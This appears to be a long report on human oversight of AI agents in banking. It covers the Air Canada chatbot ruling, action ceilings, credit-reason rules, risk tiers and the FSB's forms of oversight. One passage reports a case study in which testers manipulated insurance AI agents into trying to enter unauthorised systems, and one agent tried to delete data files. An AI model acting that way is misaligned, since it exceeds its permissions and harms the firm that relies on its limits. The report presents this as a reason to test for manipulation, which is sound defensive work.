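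The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Using the fares and taxes in the decision, the damages add up to $670.88, so two $10 addition errors cost Moffatt $20.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent. It is not a court decision (*Business Law Today*), and Hedley (2024), in a message to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a "low-level decision" that analyzes the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence. He did not rule on whether a clear contract term could have protected Air Canada. The airline told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used AI in the current sense.

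The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it is more useful than the tribunal's low rank suggests. A lawyer's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools that follow fixed programs. A bank would be unwise to expect a court to excuse a wrong answer because a more advanced system produced it.

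### A ceiling on one action and a limit on the total

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose an action ceiling for customer-facing agents. The firm gives each possible action a value for its consequence, such as the amount of a refund or the change in a credit limit. For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, it uses its own scale of severity. The agent may act alone only if:

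consequence of the action ≤ the agent's ceiling

The system sends anything above the ceiling to an employee rather than refusing it or carrying it out by default, because either could harm the customer or the firm. Aldridge and Krawciw would give a lower ceiling to an agent that acts alone than to one that drafts actions for a person to confirm.

The ceiling applies no matter how confident the agent is. Suppose the bakery's owner writes, "I don't need the second account anymore." The agent is 99 percent confident that she wants it closed, but she only meant that she would stop paying suppliers from it. A ceiling that puts account closures beyond the agent's authority would catch this error, which a rule that sends uncertain cases to an employee would miss. The firm may also want a confidence rule, since a ceiling allows any number of careless small actions.

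As with delegated lending limits, small actions can also add up. Suppose a UK card company lets an agent issue refunds of up to £200. The agent misreads a new policy and starts refunding a £150 annual fee to everyone who asks:

1,000 refunds a day × £150 = £150,000 a day

None of these refunds reaches an employee. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a limit on the total over a set period:

sum of the consequences of all actions in the period ≤ the agent's total limit

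If the company caps the total at £30,000 in any 24 hours, the agent stops after 200 of these refunds and the company reviews what happened. The 24-hour period should be rolling, because if the limit reset at midnight, the agent could pay £30,000 just before midnight and another £30,000 just after.

The company may also have five such agents, each with its own £30,000 limit. If all five use the same model, one bad update could affect them all, and together they could again pay out £150,000 in a day. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring the total across agents that share a model or a system for carrying out actions. A shared limit of £50,000 would stop all five much sooner. It would also delay refunds that customers are owed, so the company needs employees ready to take over the queue.

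One weakness of the proposal is that money paid out is a poor measure of the harm from a wrong refusal. If the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of £150, customers lose the same £150,000, but the company pays nothing and neither limit takes effect. To fix this, the company would have to count the customers' losses, which few firms have an obvious reason to do. Aldridge and Krawciw notice a similar bias in how firms judge their fraud filters.

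The other weakness is that a ceiling on actions would not have applied to Air Canada's chatbot, which took no action. Aldridge and Krawciw recognize this and count what customers foreseeably do because of a statement as part of its consequence. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the firm must estimate the value of that consequence before it knows who will ask or what they will spend. Even a correct estimate might not have helped Moffatt, because a loss of about $650 could fall below a reasonable ceiling. The combined loss would matter only if the firm counted every customer who received the same answer.

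Monitoring the chatbot for changes in behavior wouldn't have helped either. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that it had probably been wrong from the start, so a monitor that compared its answers with its earlier ones would have found nothing unusual. Checking its answers on refunds against the airline's policy before customers saw them would have been a better control. Aldridge and Krawciw haven't tested their ceilings in a working firm, and they offer no method for choosing the amounts.

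### Reasons under US credit law

Suppose the bank refuses the owner's application for a $10,000 personal loan. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require the bank to tell her about the refusal. According to the CFPB, the bank must do this within 30 days after it has all the information it normally considers.

The notice must be in writing. According to the rule quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, it must either state the bank's specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. If she asks within 60 days, the bank must supply the reasons within 30 days. These rules apply whether a person or a model refused her, so moving the decision to another authority class does not remove the bank's duty.

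The notice helps her correct mistakes and can expose discrimination. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that ECOA's notice requirements cover businesses as well as consumers, so the bakery may also be entitled to one. Notices under the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act go only to consumers and tell them when negative information about them led to a refusal.

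The reasons must reflect the actual decision. Suppose the owner leaves a question blank, but the bank has enough data to decide and refuses her because of her debts. According to the CFPB's commentary, the bank can't then tell her that her application was incomplete. An automated system can easily make this mistake if it chooses reasons from a standard list without checking which factors lowered the score.

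The CFPB gave lenders more detailed guidance on this problem in two circulars, one in 2022 on credit decisions that use complex algorithms and one in 2023 on its sample notice forms. In the 2023 circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB warned that overly broad or vague reasons break the law. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

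The withdrawal did not change the law. NCLC's summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final." A lender still has to give specific reasons for refusing someone, but it has less guidance on how specific they must be when a complicated model makes the decision.

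In 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, which took effect on July 21. They narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, restrict special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, and remove the "effects test." Under that test, a neutral policy could break the rules if it harmed one group far more than others. None of the three changes removes the duty to give reasons. But the reasons given to individual applicants can't reveal an unequal pattern, even if every notice is accurate. Without the effects test, lenders have less legal pressure to look for such patterns.

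### An explanation under EU law

The EU gives customers a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The CJEU set out what this means in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so she had particular reason to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

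An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved in its automated credit assessment. Another court then had to enforce that finding and asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used and how.

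If a bank uses an algorithm to refuse credit to a bakery's owner, sending her the algorithm would not be enough to explain the decision, because few customers could understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that it could be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell her that it used her income, debts and payment history, and that it would have approved her if her monthly debt payments had been $400 lower. She could then check whether the bank had counted a loan she had already repaid.

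Dun & Bradstreet can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against CK's. National law can't automatically exclude her right when a trade secret is at stake. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. The ruling resolves much of the problem OQ faced in the SCHUFA case, where the agency withheld the weights behind her score.

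In the US, the lender's notice must give the owner the reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a system made the decision, but it need not describe how the scoring works. In the EU, the lender must explain the process well enough for her to challenge the result, but the right in CK's case applies to automated decisions. A bank that has an employee make the final decision may therefore owe less explanation in the EU, but its US duty stays the same.

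### Appeal to a person

Giving a customer the reasons for a wrong refusal doesn't correct it. The GDPR and UK law provide a right to human intervention, but ECOA and Regulation B have no general equivalent, so an American customer often depends on the lender's own procedure for a review.

An appeal works best when the customer has information that the system lacks. For example, if an applicant was refused credit because her record shows an unpaid loan, she can prove that she repaid it, and an employee can correct the record and approve her. If the employee only reruns the same model on the same data, the applicant will get the same refusal.

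Appeals also take time. In the United States, Regulation E sets deadlines for resolving claims that an electronic transfer was unauthorized or mistaken. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a typical limit of ten business days for a preliminary finding and 45 days for a final one. The period begins when the customer disputes the transfer, even if the bank's monitoring hasn't found a problem. Moffatt waited 15 months for a ruling. It could repay the money but came too late to affect the decision to fly.

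The greater weakness of appeals is that they correct errors only for people who complain. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loan applicants, 500 of them wrongly. If 100 of those 500 people appeal and the bank's employees correct 90 of the refusals, the other 410 still have no loan. The bank's records show that 0.9 percent of refusals were corrected, but the true error rate is 5 percent.

The people who don't complain may also differ from those who do. Some don't understand the notice, can't spare the time, or assume the computer must be right. Others never receive a notice, because a chatbot wrongly told them they were ineligible and they didn't apply. Moffatt kept a screenshot and exchanged emails with the airline for months before going to the tribunal. Someone with only a vague memory of the chat would have had a much weaker case.

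Complaints can also stay constant while harm shifts between groups. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fraud system that began to rely on a characteristic linked to one group of customers. Among legitimate customers, wrongful declines rose from 11 to 25 percent in that group and fell from 11 to 5 percent for everyone else, while the overall decline rate did not change. If both groups complained at the same rate, the number of complaints would barely change either. The data are synthetic, so the example shows only that this can happen.

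Customers also rarely appeal mistakes in their favor, such as a refund they weren't owed. To measure how often its system is wrong, a bank therefore needs to check a random sample of both grants and refusals. In the example above, a sample of 400 refusals would contain about 20 wrong ones, enough to show that the true rate is far above 0.9 percent.

### What people ask AI to do with their money

People mostly use chatbots to help them make financial decisions, although much of the concern about AI agents in finance is about agents that move money. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The messages came from 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India, who volunteered their chat histories and were paid.

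The researchers, most of them at the consultancy Stripe Partners, divided long chats by topic, which produced about 505,000 conversations. They trained one model to find those about money and used a list of financial terms to select those about financial services. Another model then labeled each conversation with one or more of 12 purposes, such as comparing products or planning for retirement. Eleven of the purposes are each assigned to one of three levels of authority. At "Inform," the AI supplies facts or explanations. At "Shape," it analyzes or advises, and at "Act," it carries something out. The remaining purpose, creating content such as emails or code, has no level.

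| Share of conversations about financial services | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a conversation can have several purposes. In the United States, conversations in which AI shaped a financial judgment were almost 200 times as common as those in which someone asked it to act. Nearly all the Act requests were specific instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking. The share of requests that left the financial decision to the AI rounded to zero in both countries.

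The most common Shape purpose was solving a problem, at 27.8 percent of the US conversations and 19.7 percent of the Indian ones. This category includes questions about double charges and possible fraud. Many people therefore use a chatbot that their bank doesn't control for questions the bank's own staff might answer.

The gap between Shape and Act is so large that it is probably real despite the study's flaws, but the exact figures are uncertain. The classifier that labeled purposes scored 70.6 out of 100 on a standard measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. Real requests to act were so rare that another AI model had to write most of the training examples, so the classifier may have missed some real ones. The participants were also unusually young, with 89.4 percent of the Indian sample between 18 and 34.

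The low figure for Act may reflect what chatbots could do in 2025 as much as what people wanted from them. Few people will ask a chatbot to pay a bill if it can't access their bank account. The figures are a useful baseline, but they don't predict how customers will use an agent that their bank has authorized to make payments.

### Whether advice needs as much control as action

Bilal and colleagues argue that regulators should consider how much AI shapes financial decisions, as well as whether it executes them. Their data show how often people ask for this kind of help, but not how often they follow the advice or whether it harms them. The study gives regulators a reason to examine AI advice, but it doesn't establish how strictly they should control it, since common requests can be harmless.

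There is a good case for controlling advice less strictly than automatic transfers. A customer who receives bad advice can still ask someone else, read the terms or do nothing, but an automatic transfer takes effect before she can do any of these. If an employee had to approve every answer, a chatbot would be too slow to be useful. Firms might respond by offering less information, which would most hurt customers who can't afford an adviser.

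The case for controlling advice less strictly than actions is weakest when a firm is describing its own rules or the customer's own position. A customer can check what compound interest means in many places. But if her bank's chatbot wrongly says that she can repay her loan early without a fee, she has little reason to doubt it, and she may sell an investment to make the payment. Correcting the answer the next day won't restore the investment at the old price. If the bank's system mistakenly refunds her $80, the bank can usually take the money back. The advice is more dangerous than the refund here, so it should be controlled at least as strictly.

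The bank should control the chatbot without holding each answer for approval. It can require the chatbot to take statements about fees and eligibility from text that an employee has approved, and to pass the customer to a person when that text doesn't answer her question. The bank should also keep a record of each answer, so that when it finds a mistake it can contact everyone who received the wrong answer, including those who never complained.

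## How the class sets the review and approval required

An authority class is useful only if employees can tell from it what to do. If a bank lets an AI agent send payments "with approval," it still has to decide who approves them, how soon, and which ones need a second approver. To settle this, the bank can grade how much harm a wrong decision could cause, choose how much authority to give the system over that decision, and then assign the review.

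A higher authority class gives a system more freedom, while a higher risk grade usually means it should have less. "Level 4" on one scale can therefore describe an agent that works with few checks, while on another it can describe a decision that only a person may make.

A person can review a decision at three points. Approval before action, often called human-in-the-loop, requires someone's consent before the system can proceed. Supervision during operation, or human-on-the-loop, lets the system act while a person watches and can intervene. In review after the fact, employees check decisions that have already taken effect.

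### What makes a wrong decision more harmful

Materiality means how much harm or loss a wrong decision could cause. A bank can make a rough estimate for one day:

expected loss = number of decisions × error rate × loss per error

Suppose a refund agent issues 1,000 refunds of $80 a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong, losing $800 a day on average. An invoice agent makes 20 payments of $50,000 a day and gets 0.1 percent wrong, losing $1,000 a day on average. The average losses are close, but the refund agent makes about ten small mistakes every day, while the invoice agent makes one $50,000 mistake about every 50 days. Checking a sample of refunds each evening would soon reveal a pattern of small errors. An evening check of invoices would catch a $50,000 mistake only after the money had gone, so invoices are better candidates for approval before action.

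A later check can correct a reversible decision only if it takes place while the decision can still be reversed. The bank in the earlier example can reverse a refund for ten days. If an auditor checks refunds only at the end of each 30-day month, about two-thirds of the mistakes she finds are already permanent. A weekly check would leave at least three days to reverse each one.

Both the number of people affected and their ability to absorb a mistake matter. A $500 error is a nuisance to a company with $1 million in its account, but it may mean missed rent for someone living paycheck to paycheck. A bank that grades decisions by dollar value alone will underrate mistakes that hurt its poorest customers.

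When harm spreads quickly, as with fraud blocks, a bank needs stronger control, but a person may have no time to provide it.

Uncertainty about a system is also a reason to limit its authority. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen decisions by a new system and find no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make about 300 mistakes a day. If reviewers check 1,000 decisions and find no mistakes, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.3 percent.

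Even a large sample of ordinary cases doesn't show how a system responds to someone trying to mislead it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study of a large life insurer whose testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A bank that lets outsiders send its agent messages or documents should therefore test for manipulation separately.

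Links to other institutions can spread the harm. If a bank's agent wrongly holds a large payment, the recipient may be unable to make its own payments that afternoon. The FSB draft suggests stronger practices for institutions that are large, complex and highly connected, and for AI in their critical functions. The same payment agent could therefore need closer supervision at a bank that settles payments for dozens of others than at a small local lender.

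### Why decision support can be high-risk

A system that only advises may still need more than light control under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which researchers at the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026. The framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, the scale of potential harm and the sensitivity of its data. The scores determine which of three risk tiers the agent falls into, with Tier 3 the highest.

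The table shows five of the framework's example profiles. They illustrate typical systems, so the scores don't come from tests of real ones.

| Type of agent | Average score | Highest score | Where it gets its highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Memory, data sensitivity | 2 |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | Autonomy, memory, data sensitivity | 2 |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
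| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 | Autonomy, power to act, scale of harm, irreversibility | 3 |
| Agent that uses outside software tools | 2.08 | 3 | Reach into other systems, ways for data to leave | 3 |

The decision-support system scores 1 for autonomy and 1 for its power to act, because a person makes the decision. But it scores 3 for data sensitivity, because some systems of this kind handle regulated data such as medical or financial records, and that score alone puts it in Tier 3. ARC calls this a "critical dimension" approach and argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property.

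As with the authority profiles described earlier, an average can hide a serious risk. A physical agent such as a self-driving car can kill someone, yet its average is lower than that of an agent that only works with software.

The average score never changes the tier, although ARC presents averaging as a way to separate low risk from medium. A system is in Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and in Tier 3 if any score is 3 or the agent has full autonomy. An average of 1.5 or more also leads to Tier 2, but a system can't average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on some dimension.

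The transaction agent's profile is less convincing. ARC describes such agents as executing purchases and payments, but it scores their power to act as 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. Its rubric gives a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions. Correcting that score would raise the average to 1.42, the same as for decision support, and move the agent to Tier 3. The framework's researchers acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently.

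Tier 3 systems require outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need the board's approval before deployment. Almost every useful tool in a bank handles customers' financial data, so a bank that followed the rules strictly could put most of its systems in Tier 3. The tiers were meant to show which systems most need reviewers' time, but the bank would still have to decide that for itself among its Tier 3 systems.

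Two systems in the top tier can need different kinds of review, so a bank should record which factor led to each high grade and choose a control that addresses it. If a tool that summarizes loan files is high-risk because of the data it handles, the bank should restrict which files the tool can open and log what it reads. Requiring a manager to approve each summary would do little to stop a leak. If a payment agent is high-risk because nobody can recover the money, the right control is approval before each payment.

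### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the fullest official example of a grading system in which each grade carries fixed duties. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, introduced it in 2019. It binds federal bodies, not banks. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling a system "decision support".

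Before a department starts using a system, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions add points for risk, based on factors such as the kind of decision, the data, how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. Others give credit for protections, such as consulting experts, testing the data and offering a way to appeal.

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 percent is Level II, up to 75 percent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available credit for protections, the assessment deducts 15 percent from the risk score.

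The table gives the main requirements as revised in 2023. The Treasury Board amended the Directive again in 2025, so anyone applying the requirements should check the latest wording.

| Level | Likely effects | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Who signs off on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system may | No special sign-off |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may | No special sign-off |
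| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board |

The experts may come from government, a university, a nonprofit or a specialist contractor. The department publishes their review or a summary of it, or it can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Levels III and IV, people must also be involved at specific points before the final decision.

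The Directive separates two kinds of approval that a bank could easily confuse. At Level III, the deputy head approves the use of the system, and another official makes the final decision in each case. Both are needed because a deputy head can't know whether a particular applicant's records are wrong, and the official handling that application can't judge whether the system makes mistakes across the country. EU rules for trading algorithms require approval of the algorithm but not of each order, because nobody could approve every order.

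The change between Levels II and III is abrupt. Suppose the bakery applies for a federal grant, and the department's system has a risk score of 56 percent. That puts the system at Level III, so an official must make the final decision. If the department has enough protections to earn the deduction, the score falls into Level II and the system may reject the application on its own.

That can be reasonable if the protections reduce the harm, as a quick appeal might. It is harder to justify if the credit comes from consultation and documentation, because neither helps the bakery recover from a wrong refusal. The questionnaire also adds answers together, so low scores on many questions can partly hide a high score on one. A bank that borrowed the method should keep some decisions, such as those it can't reverse, at Level III whatever their total score.

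Despite these weaknesses, the Directive, unlike most scales for AI agents, lets an official who knows the level look up who must review the system, who makes the decision and who signs off.

### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

The FSB draft of June 10, 2026 takes a looser approach for finance. It lists common forms of human oversight and lets each institution choose among them based on the system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

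| Form of oversight | What the person does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves every decision | Before it takes effect |
| AI-in-the-loop | Responds to alerts from AI that monitors the system | During operation |
| Human-on-the-loop | Steps in periodically or when necessary | During operation or afterwards |
| Human-in-command | Decides how much autonomy the system has and sets its limits | Before operation, then as needed |
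| Kill switch | Stops or restricts the system | During operation |
| Contestability | Reconsiders a result when someone appeals | Afterwards |

The draft suggests human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. Its example of human-on-the-loop oversight is a chatbot that handles routine questions alone and alerts an employee when a customer seems frustrated. A bank can combine several forms of oversight. For automated credit card decisions, a senior manager might set the limits, an analyst might respond to alerts, and a refused customer might appeal to a third employee.

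The FSB draft also says that the people who monitor a system after deployment should not be the ones who designed it, and that the institution should document who is responsible at each stage. Those monitoring the system need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing cases quickly may have the ability and authority but little incentive to intervene.

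The draft suggests more specific controls for agents that handle money. One is to require approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value. Another is to keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. Under the first control, an agent could send a $12,000 payment once an employee approved it. Under the second, the agent could only prepare the payment for an employee to send. The second control is slower, but it still works if the agent ignores or misreads the approval rule.

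The FSB published its final report on October 15, 2026. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the main changes to human oversight. The FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A condition that passes a decision from the system to a person is called an escalation trigger.

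A transaction's value can trigger review, but risk can rise without any change in value. Suppose a bank requires an employee to review only payments above $10,000. A bakery's AI agent could then pay $9,000 without review to a supplier whose bank details changed an hour ago, even though such a change is a common sign of fraud. A risk-based trigger would send that payment to an employee and might let a routine $11,000 payment to a long-standing supplier go through without review.

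The FSB also removed its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees." According to CNA, firms should instead recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

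Banks can usefully give AI agents delegated lending limits like those they set for human staff, but much of what makes these limits safe for people doesn't apply to agents. A loan officer told to "clear the backlog by Friday" knows she shouldn't refuse everyone left in the queue, but an agent may need an explicit rule. A loan officer also doesn't gain new abilities overnight, as an agent can when an engineer connects it to another system.

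The practices remain voluntary. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB during the consultation that a menu of options could validate whatever a firm already does. The new advice on triggers only partly addresses this objection. A supervisor can now ask a bank for its list of triggers, which is easier to check than a general promise of oversight. But if one bank requires approval above $10,000 and a similar bank requires it only above $1 million, both can claim to follow the advice.

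### What the US guidance leaves out

The Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, in April 2026. According to ARC, it explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI. US banks might otherwise expect more detail from it, because model risk guidance tells them how to test, document and monitor the models behind their decisions.

This could leave only part of a single loan process covered by model risk guidance. The guidance is meant for tools like a conventional statistical model that estimates the bakery's chance of default. An agent that collects the bakery's file, runs that model and drafts a refusal is outside the guidance, even though it has more freedom to act. The bank's other duties still apply, including its duty to give reasons for refusing credit, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify what review the agent needs.

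ARC cites SR 26-2 as a reason to treat Tier 2 as the minimum for any transaction agent that deals with customers. But SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, as ARC itself points out, so it is weak support for that minimum. The possible loss of customers' money is a better reason, and it supports a higher tier.

### Oversight in power, water and transport

Operators of physical infrastructure use the same forms of oversight, but often choose among them based on how much time they have. When a tree falls on a power line, protective devices detect the fault and open circuit breakers, often within about a tenth of a second. No one could approve this in time, and waiting could damage equipment or start a fire. When engineers want to open the same breakers for maintenance, they need approval, and they can wait for an operator to confirm that other lines can carry the load.

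An AI system that took over these tasks would face the same time limits. The operator would have to classify each decision by its circumstances, because a rule such as "the system may open breakers" would cover both cases. Similarly, a bank may need to freeze an account immediately when a thief is emptying it, but it can wait for an employee's approval before closing an account over missing paperwork.

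Slower systems allow more supervision. A water company might let software adjust the dose of disinfectant within a narrow range while an operator watches the readings. Treated water can take hours to reach homes, so the operator often has time to correct a small error. Any dose outside the range requires the operator's approval. The range works like an action ceiling in finance, but it needs a minimum as well as a maximum because too little disinfectant is also dangerous.

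Many trains have a safety system with more authority to make the train safe than to put it back at risk. If the driver passes a stop signal, the system applies the brakes without the driver's permission, but a person must authorize the train to move again.

This works because a stopped train is usually safer than a moving one. Banks rarely have such a clear safe state. Freezing an account can protect the bakery's owner from thieves, but it can also stop her from paying her staff, so a bank also has to review decisions that look cautious.

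### Six decisions and their reviews

The table applies these ideas to six decisions at the bakery's bank. The entries, including the amounts and times, are examples invented for this report, and no regulator prescribes them.

| Decision | What the system may do | Reviewer | Timing of review | Escalation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a loan file | Gather facts | The loan officer who uses the summary | Before she relies on it | Documents are missing or contradict each other |
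| Recommend whether to make an $80,000 loan | Recommend | An officer with authority to lend that amount | Before the bank decides | The loan needs an exception to policy |
| Refund up to $100 | Act alone | A supervisor in the disputes team | During operation, while the bank can reverse the refund | The claim is larger, the daily total reaches its limit, or the system would refuse |
| Freeze an account | Act alone, for one hour | A fraud analyst | Within that hour | The customer objects, or the freeze blocks wages |
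| Pay $12,000 to a new payee | Act after approval | A payments employee | Before the money leaves | The payee's details changed recently, so a second employee must agree |
| Place a trading order | Act alone within set limits | The responsible trader and an independent risk team | During operation, with checks against outside records | An order or position would exceed a limit |

The file summary has the lowest authority class but isn't necessarily the least risky entry. The system reads sensitive records, and an omission could mislead everyone who handles the loan afterwards. The bank therefore limits which files the system can open, and the officer checks important figures against the original documents. She doesn't need a manager to approve the summary, because it doesn't commit the bank to anything.

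The refund and the trading order are both in the highest class, but their reviews are very different. A supervisor can review refunds over several days and reverse the wrong ones, but a trader can't reverse a completed trade, so the bank relies mainly on its order limits.

The account freeze and the large payment can both do serious harm, but in most cases an hour's delay is dangerous only for the freeze. The system may therefore freeze the account without approval, but it must get approval before it sends the payment.

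The bank also needs a default in case the analyst is too busy to review the freeze within the one-hour limit. It could restore small card purchases after an hour and keep blocking large transfers until the analyst decides. This would let the customer buy food while limiting how much a thief could take.

### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

The payment entry in the table is based on the assumption that a delay does little harm. Suppose the bakery's freezer fails on a Friday evening with $6,000 of stock inside. A repair company that the owner has never paid requires $12,000 for a replacement before it will send a van. The bank's system holds the payment for approval, but no reviewer will be at work until Monday, and the stock will have spoiled by then.

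Let *p* be the probability that the request is fraudulent. Assume that the bank can't recover money sent to a fraudster, and that holding a genuine payment costs the owner all her stock. The expected costs are:

sending the payment = *p* × $12,000

holding the payment = (1 − *p*) × $6,000

If *p* is 1 percent, the expected cost is $120 for sending the payment and $5,940 for holding it, so following the table's rule costs almost 50 times as much as ignoring it. The two costs are equal when *p* is one-third, so on these assumptions the bank should send the payment unless the probability of fraud is higher than that.

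The system should not release a payment just because the customer describes it as urgent. Fraudsters often invent emergencies to stop people from checking, and if the bank automatically released any payment labeled urgent, they would soon tell their victims to use that label. If 40 percent of the large "urgent" payments to new payees are fraudulent, sending one costs $4,800 on average and holding it costs $3,600, so the bank should hold the payment even though most of the customers are telling the truth.

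The bank needs a reviewer who can answer quickly. An on-call employee could find the repair company's number independently, phone it, and decide within 15 minutes. A decision that fast would save most of the stock if the company is real and most of the money if it isn't. The bank may be reluctant to pay for weekend staff, because the owner bears the cost of a wrongly held payment.

The payment entry in the table therefore also needs a deadline for the reviewer and an instruction for what to do if she misses it. The bank might promise an answer within 30 minutes at any hour. If nobody answers in time, it could keep holding the payment, tell the owner immediately, and offer a safer way to pay, such as a smaller deposit.

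An on-call reviewer isn't necessary when a mistake would cost little. If a fraud freeze stops an account owner from buying $40 of medicine, the bank can lose at most $40 by allowing the purchase, while a delay could endanger her health. The system should approve the purchase on its own.

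## Whether human review catches errors

A bank that requires an employee to approve an AI system's refusals before they take effect expects her to catch some of the system's mistakes. But she may accept a wrong refusal or overturn a correct one. She may also add her own bias, for example by favoring applicants from her own country. Her review can meet every legal test of meaningful human involvement and still result in more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

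### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 4 percent of them wrong, so 400 are wrong and 9,600 are right. A reviewer checks them all. She fixes 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions:

errors removed = 400 × 30% = 120

errors added = 9,600 × 2% = 192

The bank now has 472 wrong decisions instead of 400, and it has paid for 10,000 reviews. The reviewer wrongly overrides only 2 percent of the correct decisions, but there are 24 times as many correct decisions as errors, so she introduces more errors than she fixes.

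Whether review helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns. She removes as many errors as she adds when:

*c* × *e* = *f* × (1 − *e*)

*e* = *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 6.25 percent. If the system were wrong 8 percent of the time, she would remove 240 errors and add 184. If the bank improved the system but left the review unchanged, she could add more errors than she removed.

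The bank can make better use of her time by choosing which decisions she reviews. Suppose it sends her only the 1,000 decisions to which the system assigns the lowest confidence, and 20 percent of those are wrong. She removes 60 errors and adds 16, leaving 356 wrong decisions, and does a tenth of the work. This fails if the system often assigns high confidence to wrong decisions, because she never sees them.

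Errors are rarely equally bad, but counting them treats them as if they were. In the table, the same reviewer does two different jobs. She checks payments that the system would send, some of which are fraudulent, and loans that it would refuse, some of which the borrowers would have repaid.

| | Checking payments | Checking loan refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from each error she fixes | $2,000 | $500 |
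| Cost of each correct decision she overturns | $100 | $5,000 |
| Total saving from 120 fixed errors | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost of 192 wrong overrides | $19,200 | $960,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 0.33% | 40% |

If *m* is the saving from a fixed error and *w* is the cost of a wrong override, the break-even rate becomes:

*e* = (*f* × *w*) ÷ (*c* × *m* + *f* × *w*)

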